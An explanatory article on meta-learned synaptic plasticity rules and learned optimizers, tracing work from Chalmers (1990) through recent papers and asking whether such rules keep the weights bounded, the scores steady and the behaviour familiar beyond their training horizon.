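# Meta-learned plasticity rules and learned optimizers: do they keep to the objective they were trained for?

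## What does it mean for a network to learn its own update rule?

An artificial neural network consists of simple units called neurons and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron's activity affects the next, and the weights largely determine what the network does. Normally, a training algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples and then stops. The network can still retain information about recent inputs in its neurons' activity, but its weights no longer change.

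Some networks keep changing their weights while they are in use. The formula for these changes is called a plasticity rule, after synaptic plasticity, the strengthening and weakening of connections between nerve cells that many neuroscientists consider the main mechanism of long-term learning in animals. Researchers have long written these rules by hand, but they can also have a computer search for one by trying many candidates and keeping those with which networks perform well. This search is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, and a network that ends up with such a rule has, in a loose sense, learned how to update itself.

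When a network's weights are frozen, developers test the same weights that users will later rely on. A plastic network keeps changing its weights during use, so developers can test only the update rule and the weights it produces during the test. After a month of use, the rule is the same but the weights are different. Whether the network still does what the search selected it for then depends on how the rule behaves over stretches of experience that the search never scored.

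### An outer loop and an inner loop

Meta-learning of this kind runs one loop inside another. The inner loop is one lifetime of a network, which starts with some weights, receives inputs and acts on them while the rule changes the weights. Between lifetimes, the outer loop, or meta-training, scores the network's performance and adjusts the rule's coefficients, either by gradient descent (small steps in the direction that most improves the score) or by a simulated evolution of many competing rules.

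Write θ for the coefficients of the rule and w(t) for the weights at step t. The inner loop computes

w(t+1) = w(t) + F(activity at step t, w(t); θ)

with θ held constant. The outer loop looks for the θ that maximises

J(θ) = the average over lifetimes of s(1) + s(2) + … + s(T)

where s(t) is the score at step t. J is the meta-objective. T is the training horizon, the number of inner-loop steps over which the outer loop scores the rule. Nothing that happens after step T enters J at all.

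*The Evolution of Learning* (Chalmers, 1990) describes a simple early example. Chalmers encoded each candidate rule as a string of 35 bits, which specified ten coefficients and an overall scale. Each lifetime began with a small one-layer network with random weights between −1 and 1. The network saw the examples of a simple yes-or-no classification task, typically ten times over, and the rule adjusted the weights after every example. Chalmers tested the network only at the end of its lifetime, whereas later experiments often sum over the whole lifetime. He converted the remaining error into a percentage score, with 50% meaning chance, and a rule's fitness was its average score over about 20 tasks. Each generation had 40 rules. The program made more copies of the fitter ones, then recombined and mutated the copies. After 1,000 generations, the best rules averaged 92.3%. In perhaps a fifth of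 the runs, evolution arrived at the delta rule, a standard formula that engineers already knew.

Gradient descent can take the place of evolution. In *Differentiable plasticity*, Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018) gave every connection a fixed part and a plastic part. The plastic part starts at zero in each lifetime. The fixed weight, a coefficient for how plastic the connection is, and a learning rate shared by the whole network carry over from one lifetime to the next. Gradient descent tunes them between lifetimes to improve expected performance over a lifetime.

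A network usually doesn't receive the score during its lifetime. *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (Najarro and Risi, 2020) evolved rules for a simulated four-legged robot and selected them for the distance it travelled in 1,000 timesteps, but the robot's network never received that distance as an input. Its weights changed only in response to sensor readings and neural activity. After meta-training, such a network therefore runs a formula that once led to good scores, but it does not contain the objective, and nothing inside it detects when the formula stops producing good results. Some rules do receive an error signal as they run. Chalmers's rule took in the correct answer, and learned optimizers, which are small networks that output the weight updates for another network, take in gradients.

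### Where the idea came from

Several researchers reached the idea at about the same time. Networks that combined fast-changing and slow-changing weights already existed in the 1980s, but none of them had a way to learn how the fast weights should change, according to Irie and Gershman (2025) in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut's 1987 version trained two sets of weights at different learning rates. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1991), in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, proposed treating the rule as a function with adjustable parameters, using the same function in many neurons, and fitting those parameters by gradient descent or genetic algorithms. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, used one network that learns to produce weight changes for another. The first network's weights change only in training and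 are called slow weights, while the second network's weights change during use and are called fast weights. Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, brought the evolutionary version to physical robots. The robots' artificial chromosomes stored only a choice among four rules, a learning rate and a sign, with no connection strengths, and each robot began life with small random weights. On a task that required switching on a lamp and then staying under it, these robots reached a fitness of 0.6, against 0.5 for robots with evolved fixed weights, and they matched the fixed-weight robots' best value in less than half as many generations.

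### Hebb's rule and Oja's rule

Most of this early work confined the search to local rules, which use only quantities available at the connection itself. Baldi and Sadowski (2015) explain in *A Theory of Local Learning, the Learning Channel* that in a physical system where the same tissue or circuit handles both storage and processing, a connection can respond only to what is present there, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins. Local rules are short enough for a person to write down and study, but they have no term for the whole network's performance unless the designer supplies that information.

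The oldest local rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly takes part in making another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. With x for the activity of the sending neuron, y for that of the receiving neuron and η for the learning rate, the simplest formula is

Δw = η · x · y

and a rule is Hebbian when its weight change depends on this product. The trouble with the plain version is feedback. As Miconi (2016), in *Learning to learn with backpropagation of Hebbian plasticity*, describes it, correlated activity raises the weight, and the higher weight makes the activity more correlated.

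Designers have several ways to stop the runaway. Chalmers cut weights off at 20. Floreano and Urzelai multiplied growth by (1 − w), so that it dies away as the weight nears 1. Miconi and colleagues used a running average that decays, which keeps the plastic part finite but also lets memories fade to nothing when no input arrives. As an alternative without that fading they tried a rule from Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*:

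Δw = η · y · (x − y · w)

The subtracted term grows with the square of the output, so a strong connection limits its own growth. When the input statistics stay constant, the weight vector of a simple linear neuron under this rule tends towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, with a length of 1.

### One synapse, two rules

An example with a single connection shows why the training horizon matters. The input x is always 1, and the output y equals the weight w. The weight starts at 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The plain Hebbian rule adds 0.1·w at each step, which multiplies the weight by 1.1. Oja's rule adds 0.1·w·(1 − w²), which is almost the same while w is small but shrinks to zero as w approaches 1.

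| Steps | Weight under plain Hebb | Weight under Oja's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 11.7 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1,378 | 1.00 |

Suppose the meta-objective is to keep the output close to 1 over a horizon of 20 steps. The mean squared error over those steps is about 0.50 for plain Hebb and 0.52 for Oja's rule, because plain Hebb climbs towards 1 slightly faster. An outer loop choosing between the two would slightly favour plain Hebb, even though its output later explodes, because 20 steps is too short to show the difference. Over 100 steps, the same rules have errors of about 109,000 for plain Hebb and 0.11 for Oja's rule.

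Miconi used gradient descent to tune plastic connections on a task in which the network sees two labelled patterns once each and must then name them, in episodes of 20 timesteps. Some of the trained networks had plasticity coefficients that made stored associations reinforce themselves, while others had negative coefficients that made them shrink. Miconi explains that either kind leaves enough of a trace to answer correctly over such a short episode, so the training objective did not determine which kind a network learned. When he changed the task so that the labels swapped halfway through, every trained network had negative coefficients, because a self-reinforcing association grew too strong to overwrite in one step.

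A longer horizon would have exposed the instability of plain Hebb, but Oja's rule is also stable only for some input sizes and starting weights. If the input in the example changes from 1 to 5 and everything else stays the same, the increment becomes 2.5·w·(1 − w²), the corrections overshoot, and the weight is past 150 in size by the seventh step. Even with an input of 1, a weight that a disturbance pushes beyond about 4.6 swings between positive and negative values of growing size and never recovers. A claim that a rule is stable should therefore state its conditions, and a search that only presented inputs of 1 would have had no chance to find them.

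### Three meanings of "preserving the objective"

The claim that a plastic network preserves the objective it was trained for can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence. It may mean that the network's weights stay bounded, so that no weight ever exceeds some fixed size, however long the lifetime. It may mean that the score keeps up, so that the network earns about as much per step as it did in meta-training, even beyond the training horizon or in surroundings the search did not include. Or it may mean that the behaviour stays within the range seen in training, so that what the network does after long use resembles something people could have observed and judged beforehand.

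The single synapse shows that a rule can keep a weight bounded without meeting its meta-objective. Suppose the synapse's output drives a wheel, with +1 for full speed forward and −1 for full speed in reverse, and the weight still follows Oja's rule with an input of 1. In every training lifetime the weight started at 0.1 and settled at 1. If it starts at −0.1 in use, the increment is negative too, and the weight settles at −1, as well bounded as before. If the meta-objective was closeness to full speed forward, the squared error at the end of the lifetime is now 4 instead of 0, which is worse than the error of 1 for a stationary wheel. If the meta-objective was speed in either direction, the score is perfect, even though the wheel is running in reverse, which it never did in training.

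Bounded weights are not strictly necessary for the other two either. If the output passes through a function that levels off at 1, as it does in some form in most networks, plain Hebb will keep adding about 0.1 to the weight at every step while the output stays nearly constant. Such a network may appear to work for a long time, but its weights cannot grow indefinitely in a real computer, and a very large weight takes a correspondingly large correction to undo.

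Chalmers's experiment shows that limiting a network's weights does not ensure that its learning rule will maintain its score on new tasks. He capped the weights at 20 in every network. When the rules evolved on only one task, the winning rules scored 89.7% on that task but 53% on ten new ones, barely better than guessing. When they evolved on 20 tasks, they scored 92.3% on those tasks and 91.9% on new ones. The cap was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the variety of tasks.

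How well a score has held up also depends on what it is compared with. Floreano and Urzelai moved their evolved controllers from a miniature robot to a larger one with different sensors. The plastic controllers still found the switch and the lamp, and Floreano and Urzelai describe their performance as unaffected. But the average scores they report for individual controllers over ten trials are 0.499 on the small robot and 0.322 on the large one. The arenas differed, and perhaps the individuals did too, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure a loss, though it is also hard to take these scores as proof that nothing was lost. The fixed-weight controllers did far worse on the large robot, scoring 0.071.

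Behaviour is the hardest of the three to pin down, because a meta-objective usually measures little of it. In the lamp task, the score was the share of 500 control cycles, about 50 seconds, that the robot spent under the lamp while it was lit, regardless of how the robot got there. The best plastic controllers drove fairly straight to the switch and then to the light, while the fixed-weight ones looped around the arena and scored points along the way. Floreano and Urzelai accept this as a consequence of scoring results: a robot rewarded for the distance it covers may crawl instead of walk. If a rule that produced walking during meta-training later produces crawling at the same speed, the score will not change. Detecting the change in behaviour requires recording the original movements and comparing later ones with them.

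## How are local plasticity rules found?

The outer loop can tune a rule's coefficients by gradient descent or by evolution. Chalmers, and later Floreano and Urzelai, evolved rules specified by only a few numbers. Since 2018, researchers have used both methods to tune hundreds of thousands of coefficients or more, often with a separate set for every connection.

How much a successful experiment shows about a rule depends on what its designers scored, how long they scored it, and how much their tests differed from the meta-training conditions.

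### Gradient descent through a lifetime

In the differentiable plasticity of Miconi and colleagues, each neuron weighs an input by the sum of the connection's fixed and plastic parts. At step t, neuron j produces the output

x_j(t) = tanh( Σ_i [ w_ij + α_ij · H_ij(t) ] · x_i(t−1) )

The sum runs over every neuron i that feeds into j, and tanh is a function that keeps the output between −1 and 1. The square brackets hold the connection's effective weight. Here w_ij is the fixed weight, H_ij is the Hebbian trace, which records how active the two neurons have been together, and α_ij is the plasticity coefficient, which sets how much the trace counts. After each step, the trace becomes

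H_ij(t+1) = η · x_i(t−1) · x_j(t) + (1 − η) · H_ij(t)

which is a running average of the product of the two activities. A connection with α = 0 behaves like an ordinary fixed one. With a negative α, joint activity weakens the connection instead of strengthening it.

The traces reset to zero at the start of each lifetime, while w, α and η change only between lifetimes. To adjust these parameters, the program runs a whole lifetime, measures the error and applies backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks. Backpropagation works backwards from the error to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. Because the formula for the trace is differentiable, this calculation can also account for the weight changes during the lifetime. For instance, it can show that a stronger trace at step 5 would have improved the answer at step 200.

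The decay in the second formula keeps the weights bounded. Both activities lie between −1 and 1, so their running average does too, and the size of the effective weight can't exceed |w| + |α| for any input or length of lifetime. The decay also sets how fast memories fade. In Miconi and colleagues' published sample program, η is 0.01, so without further activity a trace keeps 13% of its value after 200 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. A network that recalls something well at step 200 may therefore have lost it completely by step 1,000, even though its weights are still bounded.

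Miconi and colleagues first tested the method on memory. They built a network of 1,001 neurons with about two million trainable parameters and presented it with five patterns of 1,000 bits. Each pattern appeared three times, for ten steps at a time, and a lifetime took about 200 steps. They then blanked out half of one pattern, and the network had to restore it. Only the output at the last step counted towards the score. Within about 200 lifetimes of meta-training, the share of wrong bits fell below 1%.

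Miconi and colleagues could not get networks without plasticity to do the full task at all. To compare the two kinds of network, they had to shrink the task to two patterns of 50 bits, shown for three steps at a time, and add 2,000 neurons to the non-plastic networks. An ordinary recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, still failed. An LSTM, a recurrent network with special memory cells, solved the small task imperfectly after about 500,000 lifetimes, while a plastic network with 51 neurons solved it within 2,000. The task favours plasticity, as Miconi and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers had known since the 1980s that hand-designed Hebbian networks could store and complete such patterns.

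Plasticity was competitive but not the best method on a more general test using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many writing systems. In each lifetime, the network received one labelled example of each of five characters not used in meta-training, then had to identify a new drawing of one of them. Miconi and colleagues made only the 320 connections in the final layer plastic and used Oja's rule for the trace. The network was right 98.3% of the time, while other methods with the same kind of image-processing layers ranged from 97.4% to 99.07%.

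The last test was a maze with a hidden reward that stayed in one place for a lifetime of 250 steps. Each time the network found the reward, the program moved the network to a random location, so a high score required remembering the way back. Plastic networks collected clearly more reward than non-plastic ones, but only when each connection had its own α. With a single trainable α shared by all connections, they levelled off at a low score. Individual coefficients also did better than a shared one in a version of the memory test with photographs. Much of what meta-training found is in the plasticity coefficients rather than the short formula for the trace, and the networks in the memory tests had about a million of these coefficients.

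### Networks that control their own plasticity

In these networks, every trace changes at every step, whether or not anything worth remembering has happened. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, let the network regulate the process. The network has an extra output, M(t), which takes the place of the constant learning rate:

H_ij(t+1) = clip( H_ij(t) + M(t) · x_i(t−1) · x_j(t) )

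The clip function limits the trace to between −1 and 1. When M is zero, nothing changes, and when M is negative, the connection changes in the opposite direction to Hebb's rule. Brains regulate plasticity similarly with chemicals such as dopamine, which gave the method its name. Neuroscientists call this a three-factor rule because the change depends on the two neurons' activities and a third signal. They usually still count it as local because the third signal reaches every connection.

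In a second version, the product of the activities doesn't change the trace directly. It first enters a short-lived record called an eligibility trace:

E_ij(t+1) = (1 − η) · E_ij(t) + η · x_i(t−1) · x_j(t)

H_ij(t+1) = clip( H_ij(t) + M(t) · E_ij(t) )

If a reward arrives a few steps after the action that earned it, the eligibility trace still records which connections were active during the action, so a burst of M can strengthen those connections.

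Networks with either form of modulation learned a task modelled on animal experiments, while networks with unmodulated plasticity or no plasticity did not. In each lifetime of 200 steps, one of four random 20-bit cues was the target, but the network was not told which. It was shown two cues in a row, had to indicate whether the target was among them, and received a reward of 1 or −1. When the four cues were always the same simple 4-bit patterns, networks with unmodulated plasticity also learned the task, though somewhat more slowly. Modulation therefore seems to help most when a network has to memorise an unfamiliar cue together with its value. Modulated networks also did better than unmodulated ones in the maze.

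The gains were much smaller on language. Miconi and colleagues added plasticity to LSTMs that predicted the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. Plasticity alone reduced it from 104.26 to 103.80, and modulation with eligibility traces reduced it to 102.48. In a larger model, simple modulation reduced the median perplexity from 62.48 to 61.44. Both modulated models improved on their baselines by about 1.7%, with no increase in the number of trainable parameters.

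Miconi and colleagues plotted the modulating signal, M, in several successful networks and found that it differed greatly between them. After a positive reward, M tended to go negative in one network and positive in another. Miconi's earlier networks had shown similar variation on a smaller scale, with plasticity coefficients of either sign. Two networks with equal scores may therefore react differently to a situation that meta-training did not include.

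A modulating signal applies to many connections at once, so it can't specify how each neuron in a deep network should have behaved. In *Learning to Learn with Feedback and Local Plasticity*, Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar added connections that carry the correct answer, or the error, from the output directly back to earlier layers. This feedback shifts the activity of neurons in those layers, and Oja's rule then changes the weights based on the shifted activity. Gradient descent tunes the feedback connections, the starting weights and each connection's learning rate between lifetimes.

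They compared these networks with similar ones that also used gradient descent during the lifetime. When learning ten sine curves from examples in random order, the two did about equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.00051 and 0.00057. When the curves came one after another, so that learning a new one could overwrite the old ones, the error was 0.069 with gradient descent, 0.0068 with Oja's rule in the same number of layers, and 0.0016 with Oja's rule in one layer fewer. Each figure is an average over only two networks, but the gap is large. A third plastic layer helped when the examples were mixed and hurt when the curves came in sequence, so the best number of plastic layers depended on the order of the examples.

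Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar also proved that a sufficiently large network of this kind can approximate any learning procedure, meaning any way of getting from a set of training examples and a new input to an answer. They caution that such proofs are little evidence of practical usefulness. Still, the result means that using Oja's rule locally does not by itself limit what the whole network can learn to do. Any limit must come from the network's size or from the values that meta-training gave to its other parameters.

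### Evolving a rule for every connection

Backpropagation needs a differentiable path from the coefficients to the score and has to keep track of every step of the lifetime, which becomes expensive when lifetimes are long. A simulated robot that bumps into the ground doesn't offer such a path. Evolution strategies avoid both problems because they need only the final score. With θ for the coefficients of the rule and F(θ) for the score of a lifetime under that rule, Najarro and Risi used the update

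θ ← θ + λ / (n·σ) · [ F(θ + σ·ε₁) · ε₁ + … + F(θ + σ·εₙ) · εₙ ]

Each ε is a list of random numbers, one for every coefficient. The program makes n variants of the current rule by adding a little of this noise, scaled by σ, and runs a lifetime with each. It then multiplies each noise list by its variant's score, adds up the results, and moves the rule in the direction of the sum by an amount that depends on the step size λ. For example, with one coefficient and two variants, raising the coefficient (ε = 1) might score 12 and lowering it (ε = −1) might score 8. The sum is 12 − 8 = 4, so the coefficient goes up. With many coefficients, any single comparison is mostly noise, but the average over hundreds of variants points roughly towards higher scores.

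The rule that Najarro and Risi evolved is known as the ABCD rule. With o_i and o_j for the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, the weight changes at every step by

Δw_ij = η · ( A · o_i · o_j + B · o_i + C · o_j + D )

A is the Hebbian term. B and C let the weight change in response to either neuron's activity alone, and D raises or lowers it regardless of activity. Each connection has its own A, B, C, D and η, so the rules have five parameters for every weight. The search evolved 456,640 coefficients for a simulated racing car and 61,440 for a four-legged robot.

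Each lifetime begins with new random weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and the evolved rules have to turn them into a working controller without a reward signal. Najarro and Risi compared these networks with fixed-weight networks whose weights they evolved by the same method.

The car had to drive around randomly generated tracks using only an image of the scene. Its fitness rose for each new section of track it reached and fell slightly with every frame. Over 100 test drives, the best plastic network averaged 872 points and the best fixed-weight network 711. A standard reinforcement learning method had scored 865, and the best existing approach 914. The layers that processed the image did not change during a lifetime, because it is unclear what the activities on either side of a connection would be in such layers. The plastic layers therefore learned to steer from features that evolution had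 already fixed.

For the robot, the search scored plasticity rules by the average distance that two bodies travelled in 1,000 steps, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then tested a third body that the search had not used, with damage to the left front leg. They counted the task as solved for a body if the robot moved at least 100 units from its starting point.

| Body | In meta-training? | Distance with plastic weights | Distance with fixed weights |
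|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,051 ± 113 | 1,604 ± 171 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 ± 116 | 1,431 ± 54 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 ± 95 | 68 ± 56 |

On the two familiar bodies, the plastic robot covered about a third less ground than the fixed one. Najarro and Risi suggest that it may lose time while its weights adapt, or that its larger number of coefficients requires a longer search. With the unfamiliar injury, the fixed robot barely moved, while the plastic robot walked but covered less than half its usual distance. If preserving the objective means scoring about the same under new conditions, both robots failed, though the plastic robot failed far less badly.

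The table also shows plasticity at its best, because the distances come from the highest-performing robots of a single evolutionary run. The ± figures give the spread over 100 trials of those robots, not the variation between runs. The paper gives the number of runs as three in one place and five in another. Performance on the unfamiliar injury varied widely, and only some of the plastic solutions could cope with it. Najarro and Risi do not know why, but they expect that reliable adaptation would require evolving the rules on many randomly damaged bodies, which fits Chalmers's finding about the variety of tasks.

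Najarro and Risi also tested what the rules did during a lifetime. By switching plasticity off partway through, they found that 30 to 80 updates were enough to turn random weights into ones that let the robot walk well. They then forced all the outputs to their maximum for 100 steps, which froze the robot in place, and it was walking again about 50 steps after they stopped. When they set a third of the weights to zero in the middle of a walk, the rules rebuilt a working pattern of weights within ten steps.

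If 80 updates are enough, an engineer could let the robot adapt for 80 steps and then freeze its weights, which would prevent any later drift. But the robot would then be unable to recover from later damage, and that ability is much of the reason for making it plastic.

Najarro and Risi attribute the recovery to a weight attractor, a point or cycle to which the weights return after a disturbance. They reduced the thousands of weights to three dimensions and plotted the path the weights took over a lifetime. The robot's weights followed a curve with a regular oscillation, whereas random coefficients produced no visible structure. *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a walking robot modelled on a dung beetle. Optimised rules led the weights into a repeating cycle, while unoptimised ones kept pushing them in a single direction. Later work studies such attractors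 in their own right, for example *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026).

The evidence for an attractor in Najarro and Risi's robot covers only the 1,000 steps over which the search scored the rules. The ABCD formula doesn't hold the weights in place, because it has no decay and no term that depends on the current weight. Any constant contribution from D adds up for as long as the network runs. Najarro and Risi scaled the car's weights to stay between −1 and 1 but left the robot's weights unbounded. If the robot's weights do settle into a cycle, it must come from the interaction of the network, the body and the ground, and a plot of one lifetime can't show that the cycle would last for 100,000 steps.

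Najarro and Risi also tried simpler rules on the car. With A alone, the search failed to find a working driver. Every version with more terms succeeded, although those with more coefficients took longer to evolve. Evolving the starting weights as well did not help on the robot, and on the car it left one run in three stuck below 100 points.

### Fewer coefficients than connections

Using five coefficients per connection risks overfitting, in which the rules suit the tasks used in the search and little else. Biology has much less freedom, because the human genome has far too few letters to specify a separate rule for each connection in the brain. Researchers call this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

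*Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) imposes a similar constraint by attaching the coefficients to neurons rather than to connections. The coefficient A for the connection from neuron i to neuron j is the product of one number that belongs to i and another that belongs to j, and likewise for B, C and D. For two layers of 64 neurons, this reduces the number of coefficients from 16,384 to 512. A signal from a single extra neuron scales all the weight changes.

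The rules were tested in randomly generated mazes. The network could observe only the squares around it and its last action and reward. It had eight attempts at each maze, with up to 200 steps per attempt. The plastic connections started from random values in each new maze. The evolutionary search scored the rules by the rewards from all eight attempts, and the final test used 2,048 unseen mazes of each size.

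An LSTM with fixed weights did slightly better in the smallest mazes (9 by 9 squares), but the plastic networks did better at 15 by 15 and 21 by 21. The LSTM typically started well but stopped improving by the third attempt, while the plastic networks started badly and kept improving, sometimes until the eighth attempt in the largest mazes. The compact rules, with about 1,300 trainable parameters in total, beat an LSTM with more than 20,000. They also beat the full ABCD rule in a network of the same size, even though the full rule can express everything the compact one can. Wang and colleagues suspect that the full rule's larger parameter space is harder to search, or that 12 mazes per generation are too few to prevent overfitting. But networks with roughly half as many parameters as those using the compact rules did clearly worse.

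Wang and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved over about 1,000 steps. The neurons' activity fluctuated quickly around much the same average, while the weights gradually moved away from their starting values. When the researchers removed the modulating neuron, the weights moved further and performance fell. In this task, the movement is part of how the network remembers a maze, so a monitoring system can't treat every lasting change in the weights as a sign that something has gone wrong.

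Compression does not always work well. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) cites an earlier attempt to apply the genomic bottleneck directly to Hebbian rules, which led to poor performance. Another option is to keep hand-written rules and evolve the network's wiring instead. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) does this with standard rules, including Oja's, and a reward signal that scales every weight change. Its results suggest that evolution can find wiring that works well with simple rules. This would help anyone who wants guarantees, because mathematicians have already studied the standard rules, although the evolved wiring would still need testing.

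### Sparse rewards, longer lists and readable formulas

Much of the work since 2025 concerns networks that receive feedback only at the end of an attempt. A local rule then has to credit the right connections for activity that happened many steps earlier. Maoutsa (2025), in *Meta-learning three-factor plasticity rules for structured credit assignment with sparse feedback*, searches for such rules in recurrent networks. As in Backpropamine, each connection keeps an eligibility trace, and a reward signal turns the trace into a weight change. Unlike in Backpropamine, the formula for the trace is also learned. It is a polynomial in the activities of the two connected neurons, and the outer loop learns its coefficients.

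Maoutsa also changes how the outer loop obtains its gradient. Backpropagation runs a lifetime forwards, stores it and then works backwards. Maoutsa's method calculates the gradient during the forward run by tracking how much each weight would have differed if each coefficient had been slightly larger. Its memory use grows with the number of coefficients but not with the length of the lifetime, so it suits rules with few coefficients. Maoutsa compared the result with a brute-force estimate, which reruns the learning process with one coefficient nudged up and then down, and found very close agreement over 500 trials. This shows that the method computes the right gradient over long stretches of learning, but not whether the rules it finds keep working over longer ones.

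*Learning to learn dynamical associations with reward-gated local plasticity* applies a similar approach to memories that are changing patterns of activity, such as sequences, rather than the fixed patterns stored in classical models. It calculates gradients only for the eligibility traces and estimates the rest from the rewards of sampled trials, which avoids differentiating through the whole learning process. It also looks for families of rules, in order to compare the different circuits they lead to.

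*AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) gives the clearest recent comparison between types of rule, using a simplified version of the Backpropamine design. The networks pass information in one direction only, and a small separate network computes the modulating signal from the main network's activity and from feedback on whether the last answer was correct. In one task, transitive inference, the network learns the order of neighbouring items in a hidden ranking, such as A above B and B above C, and must then work out the order of pairs it has never seen together. On the hardest pairs, networks with two modulating signals were right 98.6% of the time, against 87.8% for the ABCD rule without modulation and 76.5% for a plain Hebbian rule.

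Levine and colleagues also tested the networks under conditions that meta-training had not included. Networks meta-trained only on rankings of eight items could handle 20. When one pair was repeated many times, which disrupts what many other learning systems have already learned, the modulating signal shrank and the networks kept their earlier knowledge. The results were less robust when the networks had to learn a ranking task and then a grouping task in the same lifetime. Networks with two modulating signals scored 87.7% on the ranking and 77.2% on the grouping, but with one signal the ranking score averaged 70% and varied greatly between the three runs. In random sequences of ten tasks, accuracy fell faster than it did for two competing methods, although the accuracy of those methods levelled off at a lower value.

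Rankings may be an unusually favourable case. Levine and colleagues analysed a minimal network that could do the task and found that it stores one number for each item and compares two items by subtracting their numbers. This procedure works for a list of any length, which helps to explain the success with 20 items. No one has shown that a rule that produces walking relies on a similarly simple procedure, so there is less reason to expect it to extend as well.

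Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, aim to find rules that a person can read. Their program lists the simple products of a layer's inputs, weights and outputs, sometimes with those of the next layer. Gradient descent then finds a coefficient for each product and pushes most coefficients towards zero. The products, multiplied by their coefficients, add up to a local score for each layer, and the layer changes its weights to follow the gradient of that score.

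The tasks are still very small. In one, a three-layer network had to recognise handwritten digits from a single row of 28 pixels. On digits held out from the search, the discovered rules reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for ordinary backpropagation and 63% for backpropagation with the first layer frozen. A hand-designed alternative, which set the first layer to the directions in which the inputs vary most, reached 68%.

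Perin and colleagues made two choices that bear on stability. They tried each candidate rule on 512 random sets of starting weights and, in the digit task, improved it using only the 64 that gave the worst results. The usual meta-objective is instead an average over lifetimes, in which many good lifetimes can hide a few disastrous ones. They also ended a lifetime early whenever the largest weight in any layer rose above 100 or fell below 0.01, because the gradients would otherwise have exploded or vanished. The search therefore took no account of what a rule does once the weights have left that range, or whether it would ever bring them back. Lifetimes lasted up to 500 steps in the digit task. In a third task, where instability was a greater problem, they kept lifetimes to about 100 steps and tested the finished rules for about as long.

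## How does a learned optimizer work, and how does it differ from a plasticity rule?

A learned optimizer works from gradients, whereas most of the plasticity rules described so far work from neural activity. In ordinary training, a network's loss measures its error on the training examples, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. An optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest one subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight. Adam, the long-standing default, averages recent gradients and divides the average by their typical size. Its variant AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

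A learned optimizer replaces the hand-written formula with a small neural network. The inner loop trains another network, the target network, and the outer loop adjusts the optimizer's coefficients.

### One update, step by step

Many recent learned optimizers build on a design from Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers*. It has only 197 parameters and runs separately for every weight in the target network, with the same parameters each time. An update to one weight w goes as follows:

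1. The target network processes a batch of examples, and backpropagation supplies the gradient g for this weight.
2. The optimizer refreshes its running averages. Momentum follows a ← β·a + (1 − β)·g, typically with β at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, which reach back roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. A running scale follows v ← γ·v + (1 − γ)·g², so √v is the typical size of recent gradients.
3. The optimizer assembles 39 input numbers. They include g, w, the three momenta, the momenta divided by √v, averages of the squared gradient over the weight's row and column in its matrix, and 11 numbers that encode how many steps have passed.
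4. The small network turns these inputs into two outputs, a direction d and a magnitude m.
5. The weight changes by w ← w − λ₁ · d · exp(λ₂ · m).

The exponential is always positive, so d alone determines which way the weight moves, and m only scales the move. Both constants are usually 0.001, small enough to keep meta-training stable. With d = 2 and m = 0, the weight moves by 0.002, and m would have to reach about 693 to double that.

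The step count can give a learned optimizer input values that did not occur in meta-training. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) defines the step-count inputs as tanh(n/τ − 1), where n is the step and τ takes 11 values from 1 to 100,000. Over a meta-training horizon of 2,000 steps, the input with the largest τ rises only from −0.762 to −0.753. At step 100,000 it is 0, a value this input never took in meta-training.

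### The meta-loss and its gradient

With θ for the optimizer's coefficients and ℓ(t) for the target network's loss at step t, the outer loop usually minimises

L(θ) = the average over tasks of ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(T)

This meta-loss is the meta-objective with its sign reversed. T is again the training horizon, and researchers call the chain of T updates an unroll. Users mostly care about the final loss, but *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) uses the sum because the final loss alone would give the outer loop very little to learn from when it works on partial runs.

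Backpropagating through the whole unroll is the obvious way to reduce L, but it can be unreliable when there are many steps. Each step's weights depend on the previous step's, so the calculation multiplies together one factor for every step. A small disturbance that grows by 1% at each step is about 440 million times larger after 2,000 steps, while one that shrinks by 1% at each step falls to about two billionths of its original size. Real training runs mix both effects, and a tiny change in θ can make the target network train quite differently. The meta-loss then has cliffs and ripples, so its exact gradient at one point gives little information about which direction lowers it overall.

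Cutting the unroll into short segments avoids the huge products, but it biases the outer loop toward short-term gains. The outer loop may reward an optimizer for a quick gain in one segment that causes harm in the next. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) demonstrates this on a small artificial problem where the gradient from short segments has the wrong sign. Backpropagation failed with segments of 1 or 10 steps and needed segments of 100 steps to move in the right direction.

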